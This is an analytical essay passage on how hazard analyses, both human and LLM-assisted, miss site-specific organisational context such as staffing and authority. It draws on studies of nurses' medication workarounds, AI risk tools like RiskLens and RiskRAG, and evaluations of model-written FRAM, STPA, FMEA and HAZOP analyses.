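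Careful interviews can reveal habits that people barely notice. Van Stralen and colleagues interviewed 77 nurses on ten wards and found a step that was in none of the protocols. Before preparing a drug, nurses assessed, sometimes unconsciously, whether it was risky enough to need the second check at the bedside. They did this because there were often too few people to check everything.

### Counting deviations by watching

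Direct observation avoids some of these problems, although people may be more careful while someone is watching. Even so, observers have recorded a great many deviations:

- In the study *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration*, observers in 16 English hospital trusts found at least one deviation from local policy in 961 of 2,008 infusions, or 47.9%.
- *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* reports one or more workarounds in 3,633 of 5,793 administrations, or 62.7%, at four hospitals where nurses used barcode scanning to give medicines.
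- In the Netherlands, van Stralen and colleagues cite an evaluation from 2011–2012 in which staff followed the whole protocol in only 19% of 2,154 observed administrations. The average was 22% four years later.

These percentages are high partly because a single mistake is enough for an administration to count as a deviation. The Dutch protocol for high-risk medicines has 25 steps. If nurses did each step correctly 97% of the time, and mistakes in different steps were independent, about 53% of administrations would still include at least one deviation (1 − 0.97²⁵). A ward could therefore score badly even if its nurses did nearly every step correctly.

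The range among the English trusts matters more for context blindness than the average. The share of infusions with deviations ranged from 9.9% at one trust to 100% at another. A hospital manager could not use a generic warning that staff often depart from infusion policy to work out where their own trust fell in that range.

The observers compared each trust's practice with its own policy, so a high deviation rate might come from demanding rules as well as from careless work. For example, if a policy requires nurses to write a batch number on every label and nobody does, the deviation rate will be 100% even if every patient gets the right drug at the right dose. To interpret the rate, somebody has to know what the rule says and why people break it.

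### Deviations that protect patients

Staff sometimes break rules for good reasons. In *Errors and discrepancies in the administration of intravenous infusions*, staff reported giving patients fluids before a doctor had prescribed them, because none was available. Nurses also slowed an infusion to keep the line open when they expected the patient to need another infusion soon. Several times they noticed a wrong prescription and gave the correct treatment without first getting the order changed. In one case, though, a nurse wrongly assumed that an unusual antibiotic prescription was a mistake.

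The habit of correcting prescriptions is hard to classify because it protects patients when the nurse is right and may harm them when the nurse is wrong. A tally of deviations counts both the same way. Banning the habit would prevent the error with the antibiotic, but more patients would then receive wrongly prescribed treatment or wait for a doctor to change the prescription. To judge whether a ban was worthwhile, a manager would need to know how often nurses are right, how serious each kind of error is and how quickly a doctor usually answers.

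McMillan reports similar trade-offs. Staff in anaesthesia and emergency care tended to favour speed, sometimes because they thought it safer to start urgent treatment sooner. Staff on the wards and in intensive care tended to be more thorough. Quick preparation helped in emergencies but led to more errors in calculations and labels. Superficial double checks gave people false reassurance.

An analyst who finds a gap between the protocol and the practice has to explain how it could lead to a loss before calling it a hazard. The repeated calls to the Dutch pharmacy, for instance, are mainly a nuisance, but they would become part of a hazard if they kept interrupting a technician who was measuring a dose. The FRAM studies described here rarely include such an explanation. They are strong evidence that documents and practice differ, but much weaker evidence about how many injuries the differences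 cause.

### What a reader of every document could find

A reader, human or machine, with access to every protocol, rota and log in a hospital could find quite a lot without talking to anyone. The text of the Danish guideline, for example, had two gaps. Its main purpose was to make patients and relatives feel secure about leaving intensive care, yet none of the nine functions in Clay-Williams and colleagues' model of it served that purpose. Modelling the guideline also raised the question of who had the authority to set the transfer date.

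The protocols that van Stralen and colleagues collected had similar flaws. In one intensive care unit, the second check at the bedside was optional. Another unit's protocol omitted it and instead had nurses check the infusion pumps together at shift changes. A language model should do well at the tedious work of comparing these documents with the national guideline.

A good reader could also draw conclusions by combining documents. One internal-medicine ward had two nurses for 26 beds at night, and its protocol required a second check for every drug given by injection or infusion. Without visiting the ward, the reader could work out that each bedside check would leave nobody to look after the other patients. The reader could then predict that nurses would skip some checks, but not which drugs they considered safe enough to give alone.

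The gaps on the nine discharge wards vary in the same way. The right-hand column below is a judgment about what the documents could reveal, since van Dijk and colleagues did not test this.

| Gap that the researchers identified | Could a reader of every document find it? |
|---|---|
| Doctors have no set time for deciding who can go home | Probably, if the files show when they made each decision |
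| Doctors have not always started the discharge procedure when the patient is ready | Probably, from the same files |
| Staff sometimes discharge patients before anyone reviews the medicines list | Yes, if staff record the reviews honestly |
| Staff reconcile medicines in different ways at weekends | Perhaps, if there is no written weekend procedure |
| Nurses do not always feel equipped to explain medicines to patients | Training records might hint at it |
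| Some nurses do not know that the patient's file shows medicine orders | Hardly, because the manual would only show that the feature exists |
| Staff pass on their working arrangements by word of mouth | Only that the written protocol is out of date |

The records of the second check of high-risk drugs were inaccurate, although the table assumes otherwise. Nurses could not continue in the electronic record until they had entered the check, so most hospitals recorded it in 100% of cases even when nurses had not followed the protocol. In the two rounds of observation that van Stralen and colleagues cite, staff had done it in 53% and 48% of cases. Someone who trusted the electronic record would conclude that the problem was solved. If they noticed that 100% is implausible and found that the field is compulsory, they could disregard the figure but would still not know the true rate.

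Times in a log can also be wrong. In *"I know I shouldn't but …"*, a study of how nurses use electronic medication records, some nurses gave medicines from a printout and signed them off on the computer before or after giving them. An analyst who relied on the log would have the wrong time for these medicines, and nothing in the entry would show the error.

Human researchers miss things too, even when they can talk to staff. Van Stralen and colleagues left the hospital pharmacy out of their models because they were studying nurses' work on the ward, although the pharmacy also prepared drugs for six of the ten wards. This boundary exclusion was a reasonable way to keep the study manageable, but it meant they could have missed hazards that began in the pharmacy.

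Talking to staff takes time. *Preoperative anticoagulation management in everyday practice*, a FRAM study of how hospitals manage blood-thinning drugs before surgery, estimates the workload at 47 hours per site. A hospital could get an automated analysis of its documents in minutes, and that may be enough to find many gaps. But on the orthopaedic ward with the outdated protocol, the arrangements that had replaced it were communicated only in conversation, so the only way to learn them was to ask the staff or watch them work.

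## Inspection of tools: what automated risk analysis takes in

Someone who read every document in a hospital would still miss what staff tell each other in conversation. Most automated tools start with much less, because they are given only what somebody types about the product. What they can learn about an organization depends on what the form has room for and what the software keeps.

### RiskLens step by step

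Tang and colleagues built RiskLens for teams in the early stages of designing an AI product. A user enters the product's name, description, technologies and purposes, or picks one of 10,443 products from Product Hunt, a website where companies announce new products. The language model GPT-4o reads the name and description and chooses exactly one value in each of eight categories. It does the same for 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC, a public repository of incidents and controversies involving AI and automation.

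| Category | Possible values | Examples | Weight in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology type | 16 | Language model, computer vision | 1.178 |
| Application domain | 32 | Healthcare, finance | 1.058 |
| Scale of operation | 16 | Individual, enterprise | 0.940 |
| Deployment setting | 23 | Web app, mobile app | 0.859 |
| Output type | 23 | Generation, classification | 0.762 |
| Target user group | 30 | Professionals, general public | 0.650 |
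| Model class | 19 | Transformer, convolutional network | 0.632 |
| Interaction modality | 24 | Text, voice, touchscreen | 0.489 |

Tang and colleagues define "deployment setting" as the technical deployment, with values such as web app and mobile app, so it doesn't describe the hospital. The CT-ranking tool would probably count as software for professionals in an enterprise, whether the hospital has one radiologist at night or six. The eight categories allow about 59 billion combinations, enough to tell products apart, but two hospitals that use the same product in the same technical form would get the same eight values.

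RiskLens then compares the product with each incident and calculates a relevance score:

score = σ(β₁m₁ + β₂m₂ + … + β₈m₈ + β_text × sim + b)

- Each m is 1 if the product and the incident have the same value in a category, and 0 if they don't.
- Each β is the weight of that category, from the last column of the table.
- The term sim measures how similar the two descriptions are as texts, on a scale from −1 to 1. Its weight, β_text, is 0.503.
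- The constant b moves all scores up or down together.
- The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the total into a number between 0 and 1.

If everything except the deployment setting adds up to zero, the score is 0.5 before the setting is counted. If the product and the incident are both web apps, the total rises by 0.859 and the score becomes 0.70. The user sees the five incidents with the highest scores, along with scenarios and suggested remedies that a language model writes for the product.

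A hospital could add a sentence to its description, such as "our radiologists look at the queue only between reports". None of the eight categories covers this, so their values would stay the same. The sentence could affect the ranking only through text similarity. If it raised the similarity to some incident by 0.1, the total would rise by 0.05, about a seventeenth of what a shared "web app" label adds. The language model that writes the scenarios also receives the product information, so it might use the sentence. But a hospital filling in a form with fields for technologies and purposes would have no reason to write it.

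### What the win rates measure

GPT-4o also provided the training data for the ranking model. It rated 50,000 pairs of products and incidents from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including contextual relevance and practical implementability, and the ranking model was trained to predict each pair's average rating.

To test the result, Tang and colleagues compared RiskLens with a simpler program that ranks incidents only by how similar their descriptions are to the product's. They took 50 products that were not in the training data and paired the two programs' top five recommendations by rank. GPT-4o judged which incident in each pair was more relevant to the product's risks, without being told which program had picked each one. It chose the RiskLens incident in 212 of 246 pairs (86.2%). For 150 later products, from November 2024 to June 2026, it compared only the first recommendations and chose the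 RiskLens incident in 128 cases (85.3%).

GPT-4o may have been partly judging its own work. As a check, one of the researchers judged 50 of the pairs and a second verified the judgments, which agreed with GPT-4o's on 86% of the pairs. This is reasonable evidence that RiskLens finds more relevant incidents than text matching does, but nobody compared the recommended incidents with what went wrong where people used the products, so it isn't evidence about the hazards at any particular organization. One incident in each pair also wins even if neither is related to how the product's users work.

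One of RiskLens's losses shows what the categories can leave out. The product was a business intelligence platform meant to prompt time-critical interventions. RiskLens picked an incident about ChatGPT collecting conversations as training data. The simpler program picked one in which the company naviHealth used AI to deny insurance cover for care that patients reportedly still needed. GPT-4o preferred the second incident because the platform and naviHealth's AI both contribute to decisions with serious consequences, which was evident from the descriptions.

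### Thirteen more categories

Tang and colleagues also asked 21 graduate students and researchers, all with recent experience of AI, to use RiskLens. Each chose or invented a product, drew a diagram of how to assess its risks, worked with the tool and then revised the diagram. The participants rated their revised plans higher on all eleven measures, but the study had no control group, so part of the improvement may have come from spending up to two hours thinking about risk.

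Their comments led to 13 additional categories:

- harm categories, and how widely and how fast a harm spreads
- the types, sources and visibility of data
- country and regulatory regimes
- vulnerable groups affected
- failure mechanism, safeguards present, and the feasibility and cost of remedies

None of the 13 describes staffing, workload or authority. The closest are safeguards, feasibility and cost, which Tang and colleagues added partly to reflect limited resources and changing organizations. A hospital with one radiologist at night might well rate "read flagged scans at once" as hard to do. But the software can only record feasibility as low, medium or high, without the reason, and has to infer it from a product description. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that recording a safeguard does not show whether it interrupts a particular failure.

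The gap is not surprising, because participants were not assessing a tool in their own workplace and so had no working conditions, such as a night shift, to describe. People who work with a product every day might have asked for other categories.

With all 21 categories, RiskLens beat the simpler program in 224 of 245 pairs, or 91.4%. The researchers changed the judge's criteria at the same time, adding considerations such as jurisdiction and affected groups, so the rise from 86.2% does not show how much the new categories helped. Deployment setting, which still means web app or mobile app, has the largest weight in the expanded model.

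### What other tools ask for

*RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović et al., 2025) describes a tool for people who publish AI models. Publishers usually document a model in a "model card", which may include a section on risks. Rao and colleagues collected about 461,000 cards from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and found a risk section in 64,116. Of these, 96% had risk text identical to that of another card. Evidently, people were already copying and pasting generic risk analyses in bulk before this tool existed.

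The input to RiskRAG is a description of the model. The program retrieves the risk sections of the most similar models, along with the most similar incidents from the public AI Incident Database. GPT-4o then rewrites this material as a list. Because a model can have many uses, a second language-model tool generates several hypothetical ones, each with a purpose, a deploying organization and affected people. RiskRAG keeps the four most likely. A report on the CT model might therefore mention a hospital that the tool made up.

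In a study with 50 developers, 74% preferred RiskRAG's reports to the original cards. On a five-point scale, the developers gave the reports an average of 4.46 for covering a wide range of risks, against 3.40 for the cards. For relevance to the use in question, the averages were 4.27 and 4.04, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

IBM's open-source Risk Atlas Nexus takes a written description of how an AI system is used and returns matching risks from a catalogue that the user selects. Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Atlas Nexus*, give the example of a medical triage chatbot, for which the risks include data privacy and "confabulation", or making things up. In IBM's *Risk identification*, part of the tool's documentation, the example description is one 20-word sentence about helping customer-service agents. The documentation also shows how to give the language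 model a sample answer to imitate. The sample lists twelve risks for a medical chatbot, seven of them about data or transparency and none about staffing. IBM's commercial governance software takes in more information, using questionnaires about the model and its use to determine which risks apply.

Canadian federal departments have to complete a longer questionnaire for systems that make or support administrative decisions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation. Software adds up the points and assigns one of four impact levels, which determine requirements such as peer review and human involvement. If a department doesn't know the answer to a question, it has to select the option with the lowest score, which makes the system look safer if the question is about risk.

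This questionnaire comes closest to covering organizational context. According to *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), it covers whether the department wants to reduce a backlog, whether anybody is accountable for the system, and whether clients, journalists or auditors have raised problems with the existing service. It also covers whether the project will have major effects on the number or roles of staff. None of the risk questions covers how a staff shortage might affect the use of the system, although a department could mention this in a free-text answer.

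One completed form, Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, gives some idea of what departments write there. It uses an older version of the questionnaire and covers a model that sorts a backlog of employment-insurance recalculations, much as the CT tool sorts scans. Cases can be closed if the model predicts no change, so officers can spend their time on the others. The department says the worst outcome is that the model wrongly predicts no change for somebody who is owed more. Officers make random checks and recalculate a claim if the claimant asks about it.

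How well these safeguards work depends on whether officers have time for the checks and whether claimants know to ask. The form had no question about either. The department gave the same paragraph, about reducing the backlog and easing officers' workload, in answer to six different questions, including why the effects on people's rights would be small. It answered "No" to major effects on staff and "No" to having a way for users of the system to give feedback. The result was the lowest impact level, which has no specific requirement for staff training. This is only one form, but someone inside the organization filled it in, so lack of access to the organization does not explain what it left out.

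| Tool | What somebody has to supply | What the software supplies |
|---|---|---|
| RiskLens | A product's name, description, technologies and purposes | Categories, similar incidents, scenarios, ratings and remedies |
| RiskRAG | A description of an AI model | Risks of similar models, incidents, and invented uses and deployers |
| Risk Atlas Nexus | A description of a use, and a choice of risk catalogue | Matching risks and related controls |
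| Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Answers to 106 questions | A score, an impact level and a link to the requirements |

### Two hospitals, one description

The queueing model used earlier shows how far apart two hospitals with the same description can be. At the first, radiologists finish the report in hand. At the second, they break off as soon as a flag appears, so a flagged scan waits only behind other flagged scans. With the same symbols and figures as before, the average waits for a flagged scan are:

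| | Formula | Quiet night (10% busy) | Crowded day (80% busy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital | ρS / (1 − ρ_f) | 3.0 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Second hospital | ρ_f S / (1 − ρ_f) | 18 seconds | 2.6 minutes |

The wait is ten times as long at the first hospital, and the emergency doctors there may also have stopped phoning. A tool that has only the description cannot distinguish the two hospitals, so any list it gives of the hazards present will be wrong or incomplete for at least one hospital.

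A language model can give different answers to the same question, but this does not help it tell the two hospitals apart. If it reports the unread scan as a hazard with probability q each time, it is right about the first hospital with probability q and about the second with probability 1 − q. Whatever q is, the model gets one hospital right on average, and its chance of getting both right is q(1 − q), which is at most 25%. A more capable model might have a different q, but q would still be the same for both hospitals.

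The weakest point of the argument is its assumption that descriptions are identical, since real ones rarely are. One hospital might write "for the on-call radiologist", which hints at a single person working at night. A capable model could notice such a hint where a weaker one would not, so capability does help when the description contains hints. RiskLens would lose most of them when converting the description into its categories. The argument also does not apply if a tool looks up the hospital by name or receives internal company records, because the inputs are then no longer the same.

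A human analyst with only the description would be in the same position, but is more likely to notice that information is missing and ask for it. RiskLens had a value for every category for all 755 products from the later period, but Tang and colleagues caution that complete categories are not necessarily accurate. If software always fills in every field, the user can't tell which values came from the description and which were guesses. Tang and colleagues suggest that future tools mark which values are guesses, so that users can add what the description lacks.

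### Hazards with an "if"

A good model can describe the hazard conditionally, without stating that it is present: "If radiologists read the queue only between reports, a flagged scan may lie unread while the emergency doctor assumes that someone is reading it." This is true of both hospitals. Such conditional wording is the best reply to the argument, and it largely refutes the claim that a generic analysis has to be false.

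Adding conditions to warnings makes the list longer. The condition in that sentence is only one fact, but the danger on a quiet night also depends on having a single radiologist on duty and on doctors no longer telephoning. If 20 yes-or-no facts about a hospital might matter, there are 20 single conditions, 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, or 1,350 possible warnings in all. A sensible model would leave out nearly all of them, and greater capability should help most with choosing which to keep.

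Existing tools already produce long lists. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for STPA, a method for identifying unsafe control actions. For every action by every controller, the tool creates four slots, one for each way the action could be unsafe, and the language model has to fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply. With models from five vendors, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system.

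RiskRAG found more of the risks that developers had listed themselves when it drew on more model cards, but its own lists grew much longer. With the five most similar cards, one version found 71% of those risks, and 32% of its entries matched one of them. With fifteen cards it found 78%, but only 15% of its entries matched. Its lists therefore grew from roughly two entries for every risk the developers had listed to five. Rao and colleagues point out that some unmatched entries were real risks the developers had left out, while others repeated each other in different words. They chose ten cards, partly to avoid the longest lists.

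Somebody also has to check each condition. For the unread scan, this might take ten minutes of talking to a night radiologist or looking at the times when scans were flagged and opened. A hundred checks would take about 17 hours, compared with 47 hours per site for the FRAM study of blood-thinning drugs. A conditional list could therefore be a quick way to decide what to ask, provided someone asks the people who do the work. If a manager goes through it at a desk and ticks "not applicable", the result is work-as-imagined again. Even a proper check can mislead if the question is too general, as it was for the Dutch nurses who reported doing the second check.

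### Where the incidents come from

A model needs information about how organizations go wrong to write useful conditions. RiskLens and RiskRAG get part of this from incident databases, so it matters who reports the incidents. Users of the AI Incident Database can submit incidents but must provide sources, mostly news articles, and editors review the submissions. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the coverage and detail of AIAAIC's public records limit what RiskLens can recommend.

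*The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) covers all 1,256 incidents in the AI Incident Database up to November 2025. The researchers used the language model GPT-5 to classify 286 of them as having happened at work and to match 214 of those to particular job tasks. They then looked for mismatches between each AI system's traits and the traits workers wanted, using twelve pairs of opposites such as basic versus precise and fast versus explainable. A mismatch counted as a cause if GPT-5 judged that the incident would not have happened had the system shown the opposite trait. By this test, mismatches caused 179 of the 214 incidents, or about 84%.

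An incident can have several causes, so the figure does not mean that organizations caused only the other 16%. The researchers did not code for staffing, workload or authority, so they have no count of how often the database records them. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues say their definition does not rule out other factors, and they leave "contextual organisational fit" to future work. They also attribute 74% of the mismatched tasks to developers, but base this on a survey of 197 developers' preferences, not on interviews with the people who built the systems in question.

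Some of the underlying news reports contain organizational facts. In one incident, an AI system made decisions about technicians' field work that staff could not override, and engineers said that "the automation team was unable to turn off the bot". This is a problem of authority, but the study described it as a system that was too "definitive" when engineers wanted it to be "open". Much as in RiskLens, the source contained more information about the organization than the categories could record.

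Many organizational failures probably never reach a database. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues warn that their database mostly contains newsworthy harms, with a focus on the United States. A scan left unread at three in the morning is unlikely to count as newsworthy. The tool ranked the scan correctly, but the patient was treated late, and the family may never learn that AI was involved. Suppose organizational failures are as common as obvious AI errors, but obvious errors are 50 times as likely to be reported. Organizational failures would then make up about 2% of the database, and a tool that learned from it would treat them as rare.

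RiskRAG can amplify this bias because it prioritizes risks that have appeared in recorded incidents. A larger database would not necessarily help. The RiskLens collection grew from 346 incidents to 2,034, but Tang and colleagues note that a repository can grow and still omit an important distinction. For example, adding more reports would not show who was on shift if the new reports also left that out.

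## Tests: machine-written hazard analyses against expert ones

A tool with no field for staffing might still produce useful warnings about it, because language models learn from a great deal of writing about how people work. To test this, researchers have had models analyse real systems, then asked experts to judge the results or compared them with experts' own analyses. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 2. A current model may well do better where these models reasoned badly, but with the same input it would still lack any facts about the site that they lacked.

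### A chatbot and the emergency CT pathway

In *How can large language models assist with a FRAM analysis?*, Sujan, Slater and Crumpton (2025) used Google's chatbot Bard to model a process much like the one in the invented hospital. An emergency doctor at an English hospital requests a CT scan, the radiology department decides how urgent it is, the patient has the scan and a radiologist reports on it. The researchers told Bard to act as a human factors professional and list the main functions, from the request to the report, for "a large hospital in England".

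Bard listed eight functions, but none covered moving the patient from the emergency department to the scanner. When the researchers pointed this out, Bard added three more: requesting a transfer, assigning a porter and transporting the patient. The information was already available to the model, so a more capable model should make this sort of omission less often.

The researchers then asked how the output of each function might vary. Bard's answers were mostly about errors, misunderstandings and failures to follow guidelines, and its remedies were mostly clearer protocols and closer monitoring. Sujan and colleagues had expected trade-offs. They explain that a radiologist has to divide the day between triaging new requests and reporting on scans, and may prefer to finish a complex report before looking at new referrals. Almost the same habit makes the CT tool useless at night in the invented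 hospital. Only the human analysts thought of this trade-off, although one of them already knew the pathway.

Bard did better when Sujan and colleagues told it to play an experienced radiographer and criticize its own model. It mentioned that staffing levels fluctuate, that radiographers are in short supply and that scheduling is less linear than the model suggested. The researchers agreed that an analysis of work-as-done needs all of these. Bard had received no new information about the hospital, so changing the prompt was enough to add organizational context. When it played an independent safety expert instead, its suggestions were too generic to be much use.

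The radiographer's points would apply to nearly any English hospital. Bard could mention a shortage of radiographers because people have written about it, but it had no information on how many were on duty at a given hospital on a given night. Sujan and colleagues similarly distinguish general knowledge, which is available to a model from many published studies, from knowledge of the setting under analysis. They judged Bard's general knowledge detailed enough to cover the main variations in this pathway. This is encouraging, but they had no reference analysis to compare it with, and they describe the study as a reflection on how to use such tools, not an evaluation.

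The researchers' second example was aircraft ground movements at a major airport, a subject in which they had little expertise. ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 produced 14 functions, with fewer organizational and background functions than in the hospital model. The researchers had spotted the missing patient transfer because they knew how hospitals work. They warn that an analyst without such knowledge may miss similar gaps.

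A model can also fill gaps in its information with guesses. *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis* (Hildebrandt, 2026) lists "unsupported plant assumptions" and "generic human-factors prose" among the predictable failures when models help estimate how people perform in industrial plants. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026) similarly warns that a model's output about a medical device may be plausible but have little support in the actual device. A reader who doesn't know the site cannot easily tell such a guess from a fact.

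Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA and FRAM without help. ChatGPT's answers were generally more comprehensive, but neither model used systems thinking or followed up on its own earlier output. Failing to follow up is a serious fault in STPA, where each step depends on the one before. Software that tracks the steps, such as the STPA tool built by Tetteh and colleagues, can prevent some of these lapses.

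### Advice for a hammer, a steak or an airplane

Collier, Gruss and Abrahams (2025), in *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, tested GPT-3.5 on six types of consumer product, including hammers, window blinds and fire extinguishers. They gave it only the name of the product type and asked for failure modes, an FMEA table, remedies and advice. Thirteen product safety professionals then provided 24 assessments of the output for five of the products.

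| What the experts rated | Share rating it good or better |
|---|---|
| Completeness of the failure modes | 79% |
| Accuracy of the failure modes | 71% |
| Severity scores | 46% |
| Likelihood scores | 30% |
| Detection scores | 35% |

The experts were often surprised by how many failure modes GPT-3.5 listed, but for fire extinguishers it missed the pressure vessel, a major component that needs regular inspection. Several found the advice too general. One complained that it would make just as much sense with "steak, car or airplane" in place of "hammer". Another objected that the advice assumed a workplace and recommended protective equipment for every use. The prompt did not specify where people would use the product, so the model had to either guess or cover both workplace and non-workplace use.

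Generic answers are unsurprising when the input is one word. Collier and colleagues tried several standard ways of improving the prompts, but the answers remained vague. They also gave the original prompts to GPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity. Each covered somewhat different hazards, so combining their lists would cover more, but the researchers found this very burdensome to do by hand.

Giving the model documents should help. Gültekin, Lilja and colleagues (2025) tried this for self-driving forestry machines in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment*. They used a small version of Llama 2 that could run on local computers, because the documents were confidential. The model could search 33 documents, including project information and an example risk assessment from the railways. Twelve safety and cybersecurity experts tried the model and reviewed a risk assessment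 it had written.

None of the twelve considered the assessment trustworthy. Nine said it was missing information, and five found parts of it too generic. It listed assets such as "Software Component", which almost any system has, and did not name an owner for each asset. Some of the 33 documents were also generic, such as an industrial cybersecurity standard, and the researchers concluded that searching them could bring in useless general information. A current model would probably make better use of the documents, but it still couldn't name an asset's owner if the documents didn't include that information.

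Some of the experts defended the generic items, saying that people who know a system well tend to concentrate on its peculiarities and can miss obvious risks. Ten of the twelve said they would use the model in their work, and nine liked the idea of having it criticize an assessment someone else had written. A generic list may therefore be more useful to people who already know the system than to people who hope to learn about it from the list.

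### Who checks the treatment plan?

The best evidence that models can identify organizational hazards comes from radiotherapy. The Radiation Planning Assistant, an AI system from MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, outlines organs and tumours on CT scans and drafts treatment plans. Two earlier expert FMEAs of it had listed 68 and 290 failure modes. *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for failures that these analyses had missed. Physicists, engineers and software developers each chose a model, such as ChatGPT-4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, and questioned it however they liked.

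The models produced 190 candidate failure modes. The team discarded 44 as meaningless or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates, which left 79 that were not in the earlier analyses. The experts scored each from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detectability, where a high detectability score means the failure is hard to detect. Multiplying the three scores gives the risk priority number. Only three of the new failures scored above 125, the threshold for high risk in an earlier study, and all three were about people's responsibilities.

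| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality check bypassed because staff assume the system has done it | 8 | 5 | 9 | 360 |
| Responsibility silently deferred to others | 8 | 4 | 8 | 256 |
| Nobody designated to check the outlines | 6 | 4 | 8 | 192 |

These hazards resemble the case of the emergency doctor who sees a flag and assumes somebody is already reading the scan. Language models can evidently suggest such hazards, even for a specialized product.

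It is less clear how much the models contributed. Experienced people steered them through repeated prompts, and nobody gave a similar group the same time without a model. The second of the earlier FMEAs, done without language models, also found many failures that the first had not listed. It had already included "necessary physics QA not performed", which is close to the top item in the table. Nair and colleagues count the new version as different because they attribute it to confusion over roles and the old one to excessive trust in automation.

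A model also suggested hesitation to raise concerns or ask questions as a failure mode, and the team's human experts discarded it as "not meaningful", meaning too vague to act on or implausible for this workflow. Their decision is understandable, because an FMEA needs a failure that belongs to a step in the process, and reluctance to speak up could affect any step. But such reluctance can be a real hazard, so its removal matters for context blindness.

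Nair and colleagues showed the ten highest-scoring failures to two groups of users in South Africa. Both groups said the risks about responsibility were possible but that they had safeguards, since medical physicists checked the plans and radiation oncologists did a final review. But they agreed that staff could become complacent if they believed the system had "already checked everything" and nobody had clear responsibility.

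So the models produced a question that would suit any clinic, and each clinic had to answer it for itself. Those answers are work-as-disclosed, since nobody observed whether the physicists still did every check on a busy day. The Dutch nurses had also reported a second check that most of them did not usually carry out in full.

### Matching the experts' worksheet

In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini the same prompt and the same diagram of pipes and instruments. All four models wrote HAZOP worksheets that scored above 86% for similarity to one prepared by experts, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid.

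The two results are compatible because a scenario can resemble an expert's in wording and structure and still be wrong. "The valve sticks open and pressure rises" differs by one word from "the valve sticks open and pressure falls", but for a given pipe only one may be possible. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet. At these rates, between 7 and 13 of them would be valid. Most of the suggested safeguards were procedures, which depend on people following them. Assuming that people will do so is unwise if nobody has studied how they work.

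The workflow that Liang and Sin (2026) describe in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* can generate about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes. But they had few industrial worksheets to compare these with, so they relied on experts' opinions and comparisons between models. In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) likewise asked system experts to review a model's analysis of portable equipment for producing drinking water.

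A much larger test used models from 2026. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, collected 3,000 hazard analyses from car industry projects, all about a car that produces drive force when it shouldn't. Certified safety engineers had written them in workshops. The models received a list of conditions such as the road, weather, speeds and distance to other traffic. They had to describe the hazardous event and then rate three things:

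- exposure, or how often the situation arises
- severity of the possible injuries
- controllability, or how well the driver or others could avoid harm

A fixed table in the car industry's safety standard converts the three ratings into a safety class. The lowest class requires no special safety measures. Classes A to D are above it, and D is the strictest.

Wu and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 1,000 of the cases. Another language model scored their answers against the experts' versions. On a sample, its scores agreed well with those of engineers. On a scale from 0 to 1, most models scored above 0.9 for identifying who was at risk, but none scored above 0.20 for describing the hazardous event as the experts had.

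The models also did poorly on the safety class. GPT-5.5 did best, with a macro-F1 score of 0.261, and chose the right class in 41.5% of cases. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare classes as much weight as common ones. A few simple rules about speed, weather and distance, with no language model, scored 0.171 and beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. Two engineers who reviewed each case agreed about 90% of the time, though they were checking existing entries, which is easier than starting from nothing.

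Asking the models to write out their reasoning first often made their results worse. The share of class A, B and C cases that they wrongly put in the lowest class rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. These mistakes could leave a dangerous malfunction without the safety measures it needs.

Wu and colleagues inspected the errors in the hazard descriptions and found that models often left out important context, such as a bend, a slippery road or poor visibility. In one example, a car is travelling at 40 km/h on an urban road, and another car is 33 metres ahead at 20 km/h. The experts described a collision on a downhill road with a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model described a collision on a "straight urban road" and mentioned neither the slope nor the distance.

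The distance was in the input, so a better model could have included it. The published scenario does not include the slope, so a model given only that text could not have known about it. Its output could still have included a question about whether the road was level, or at least left out the added detail that the road was straight. Counting both omissions as the same error makes it hard to tell how much a more capable model would help.

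Tetteh and colleagues found some evidence that more capable models do produce better analyses when the description contains enough clues. They had pairs of models analyse a description of the researchers' own STPA tool and counted how many of eight safety principles the analyses covered, such as keeping a log of every call to a model. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together covered all eight, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini covered three. The Claude models also covered all eight for a second tool, a code reviewer whose description never mentions logs or fixed model versions.

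The comparison has weaknesses. The researchers wrote the principles themselves and counted them by searching for keywords. The older pair also covered six of the eight in one run without any guiding principles in its instructions, so capability may not explain the whole difference. Still, these hazards follow from what an AI tool is, so a capable model can work them out for a tool it has never encountered, just as it could work out that somebody has to move a patient to the scanner.

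### A perfect score with the night shift missing

None of these comparisons would reveal a hazard that both the model and the experts had missed. A HAZOP worksheet based on a piping diagram describes the plant as its designers intended it to run. The model's worksheet and the experts' can agree perfectly even if neither considers what operators do when they are short of staff.

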